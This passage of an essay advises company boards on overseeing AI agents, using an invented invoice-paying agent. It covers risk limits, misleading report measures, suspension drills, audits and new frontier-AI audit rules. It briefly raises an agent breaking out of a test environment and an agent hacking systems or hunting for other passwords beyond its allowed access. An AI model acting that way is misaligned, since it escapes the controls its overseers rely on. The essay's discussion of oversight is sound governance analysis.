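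Another warning boards should take seriously, according to Matera, is evidence that the monitoring itself has stopped working. If alerts about the invoice agent fall by half while suppliers' complaints double, the board should doubt that the alerts are reliable. Directors who keep relying on them may later struggle to show that they acted in good faith.

The argument is therefore convincing when safety or legal compliance depends on an agent's work, but weak for many other agents. For an agent that pays invoices, the board's best reason to pay attention is the money at stake.

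### What a board can require without managing

A board decides how much harm is acceptable and who is accountable for it, and leaves the methods to management. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks clearly, maintain ways to escalate problems, and keep records made at the time. The table applies this to the invoice company, using invented figures.

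| The board requires | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| A statement of acceptable risk | At most 750 wrong payments a year; controls must keep any single loss below €250,000 |
| Forbidden uses | No agent may change a supplier's bank details |
| A responsible executive | The finance director answers for every agent that can move money |
| A responsible committee | The audit committee reviews agents four times a year |
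| Regular reports | Two pages a quarter, with the same measures each time |
| Immediate notice | The chair hears of any loss above €250,000 on the same day |
| Approval of exceptions | Only the committee can lift a ban, for at most 90 days |

The statement of risk needs numbers, because nobody could tell when the company had exceeded a "low appetite for AI risk". An annual limit is slow to reveal a problem. If the agent's error rate tripled on 1 January, the company would make six wrong payments a day and reach the limit of 750 only after 125 working days. The first quarterly report would show the change sooner, with an estimate of about 375 errors instead of 125.

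Naming an executive also has a legal effect. Matera notes that a case about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to officers within their own areas of responsibility. The finance director in the table could therefore face a claim for ignoring warnings about the agent, even if those warnings never reached the board.

A board can most easily slip into management when it handles exceptions. If the committee had to approve every new permission, it would spend its meetings on technical details it cannot judge, and the approvals would soon become routine. It should decide only on exceptions to its own bans. Management should also keep control of the €50,000 threshold for human review, since the right level depends on staffing and on how many errors the clerks catch. But directors do need to know that nearly all the errors fall below the threshold.

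### What boards do now, and whether they need AI experts

The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 695 directors and executives in 56 countries for a 2025 report. Of these, 31% said AI was not on their board's agenda, down from 45% in the previous survey, and 66% said their board had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI. The accounting firm EY reviewed filings by 80 of the 100 largest US companies in 2025 and found that 40% had given a board committee responsibility for AI, up from 11% a year earlier. Both firms sell advice on the subject, and the figures predate much of the growth in agents. Agenda items and committee duties are also weak evidence of whether a board has ever tested a control.

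Deloitte's 66% figure is an obvious reason to appoint directors with AI expertise. Directors need to understand a report before they can challenge it, and Boeing chose people with relevant expertise for its safety committee. Companies seem to be moving in this direction. In EY's review, 44% mentioned AI when describing their directors' qualifications, up from 26%, although the mention could refer to a career in machine learning or just a two-day course.

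Critics reply that a board of ten cannot have a specialist for every risk, and that other directors may stop asking questions about AI once one of them is seen as the AI specialist. Technical knowledge also becomes outdated quickly. Matera finds that the law does not require directors to understand a model's inner workings. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith, but not blindly, on competent officers and outside experts.

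The invoice company probably doesn't need an AI specialist on its board. If the finance director reports that 99.9% of payments are correct, a board member has to ask how many payments people checked, who chose which ones to check, and whether the checkers would have noticed an error. An experienced audit committee member already asks such questions about stock counts and unpaid bills. The board of a company that builds AI models has to judge whether an agent could break out of a test environment, so at least one or two of its directors should understand the evidence themselves.

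### Measures that reveal failure, and measures that hide it

An accurate board report can still conceal a control that doesn't work. For example, the invoice company could report the share of large payments that a person approved, but this is always 100% because the payment system won't release them without that approval. It would be 100% whether clerks caught 80% of errors or only 13.6%, the rate of Anthropic's testers. The figure is useful once, to confirm that the approval step exists.

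| Measure | Failure it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Reviewers approve without looking | The planted errors are too easy |
| Time to suspend an agent in an unannounced drill | Nobody knows how, or nobody dares | The drill uses a test agent |
| Share of agents with a named owner | Nobody responds to an agent's alerts | Unknown agents are missing from the list |
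| Near misses compared with actual losses | Errors get past every control | Staff stop reporting near misses |
| Share of actions a person approved | Someone has bypassed the approval step | It stays high when reviewers catch nothing |

The company should measure the time to suspend an agent from when someone raises the alarm to when the last payment leaves the bank. The agent makes 250 payments an hour, so 500 go through if suspending it takes two hours, and 25 if it takes six minutes. If the company holds all payments until 5 p.m., the drill should test whether staff can cancel the held payments before then.

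To measure what share of its agents have a named owner, the company has to count the agents from a source that their owners do not control. Suppose management lists 40 agents, all with a named owner, and reports 100%. If the system that issues logins shows 52 agent accounts, the true figure is 77%, and the board should hear about the other twelve agents.

Directors can easily misread a rise in near misses, which can mean that the controls are catching more errors. Suppose the agent makes 125 errors every quarter. Staff stop 25 of them before the money leaves in one quarter and 50 in the next. Near misses have doubled, but the agent makes no more errors than before, and the controls now stop 40% of them instead of 20%. If the board treated the rise as a failure, staff would learn to stop reporting near misses.

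A report of "no errors found" can also be weak evidence if clerks checked few payments. If they checked 100 payments in a quarter, they would have a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of finding no errors even if the true error rate were 1%, ten times what the company approved. The report should therefore always give the number of checks next to the number of errors.

Any measure becomes less reliable once someone's bonus depends on it. If the finance director's pay rises with the catch rate, the planted errors will probably become easier to spot, so somebody outside the finance department should design them.

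### How directors can test a control

Directors can run some tests without any technical skill. A member of the audit committee could pick one payment and ask management to reconstruct it within a day, showing the invoice, the order, the model version and who approved it. The director should pick the payment from the bank statement rather than the agent's log, because a payment missing from the log could not be picked from it.

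The chair could also order a suspension drill on an ordinary working day and have someone independent time it. The drill delays some payments, so the finance director should have a way to pay urgent invoices by hand. The committee learns most if the person who normally operates the switch is on holiday.

For a broader check, the committee can draw controls at random and ask to see each one tested. Suppose the company has 60 controls on its agents and 12 of them do not work. If the committee draws five a quarter, it has a 69% chance of finding at least one of the 12 in the first quarter. If only three of the 60 are broken, the chance is 23%, rising to 71% over a year if the committee never draws the same control twice. Random testing is therefore a good way to expose widespread neglect, but it can easily miss a single fault. The few controls that prevent very large losses, such as the ban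 on changing bank details, need a test every quarter regardless of the draw.

The board cannot learn from testing whether the company has the right controls. A payment limit may work perfectly while the agent accepts a three-year contract that nobody thought to forbid. Directors can ask management each year which recent incidents at other companies could have happened at their own, and what would have stopped them.

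### Internal audit, certificates and outside auditors

Internal audit, the employees who check the company's controls and report to the board's audit committee, should do most of this testing. At the invoice company, the finance department runs the agent, so it should not also test it. Internal auditors could design the planted errors and attempt forbidden actions from the agent's account. On the earlier estimates, these two tests cost under €2,500 a year in staff time. If the auditors lack the skills to examine a software agent, or the company has no internal auditors, as is true of many smaller companies, the committee can hire an outside tester for a few days.

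ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. A certification body checks that the company has an AI policy, assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter check each year. A certificate covers how the company manages AI but sets no maximum error rate for any agent. A company whose clerks catch only one error in seven could still be certified if it had a process for dealing with such findings.

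A board should also read the scope of a certificate, which may cover only one product or office. A certificate held by the agent's vendor applies to the vendor's processes. It gives no assurance about the permissions that the invoice company's own staff gave the agent, and PocketOS's trouble began with permissions like these.

Companies listed in the United States have an outside check on some agents. Management must assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the financial auditor must give an opinion on them. An agent that pays invoices and records the payments may well fall within that work. But the auditor looks for errors large enough to distort the accounts, so 500 small wrong payments might go unreported. A board that wants an opinion on the agent itself has to commission one. It should ask for tests over several months, because a one-day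 review of documents can confirm only that someone designed the controls.

The law firm Cooley (2026) says AI audits are harder than familiar ones because auditors have to assess judgements about a model's safety and whether measures against its risks work. Cooley also warns that regulators can use a candid audit report to find a company's weaknesses, and that the report can become evidence in court. This is a reason to involve lawyers in planning the audit, but a poor reason to avoid one, since the faults exist with or without an audit.

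### What the new audits of AI developers cover

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a White House accord on the most advanced AI models. Under its four layers, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The companies agreed on dates in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

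| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| A team of its own that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by the board committee (a goal only) | 31 January 2027 |

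All of this is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law. Stan points out that the companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

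Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law requires a yearly independent audit of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York require no such audit of the developers they regulate. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report.

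The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also has fairly strict rules on auditor independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents at the developer's premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but they could also slow the audit and make it harder for others to check.

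The invoice company's directors cannot learn from either scheme whether their agent works. The Illinois audit examines how a developer manages catastrophic risks, meaning mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, as in California's law. A €3 million loss from wrong payments is hundreds of times too small to qualify. The auditors also will not look at the vendor's invoice product, the permissions the company gave it or the clerks who review its payments.

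The published summaries could still help directors judge the risk that an agent will access systems it shouldn't. The accord's internal controls are meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and the invoice agent holds a login to the company's bank. If an auditor finds that a developer's controls against such behaviour are weak, the board can ask the finance director what the agent could reach if it searched for other passwords, and have internal audit test this.
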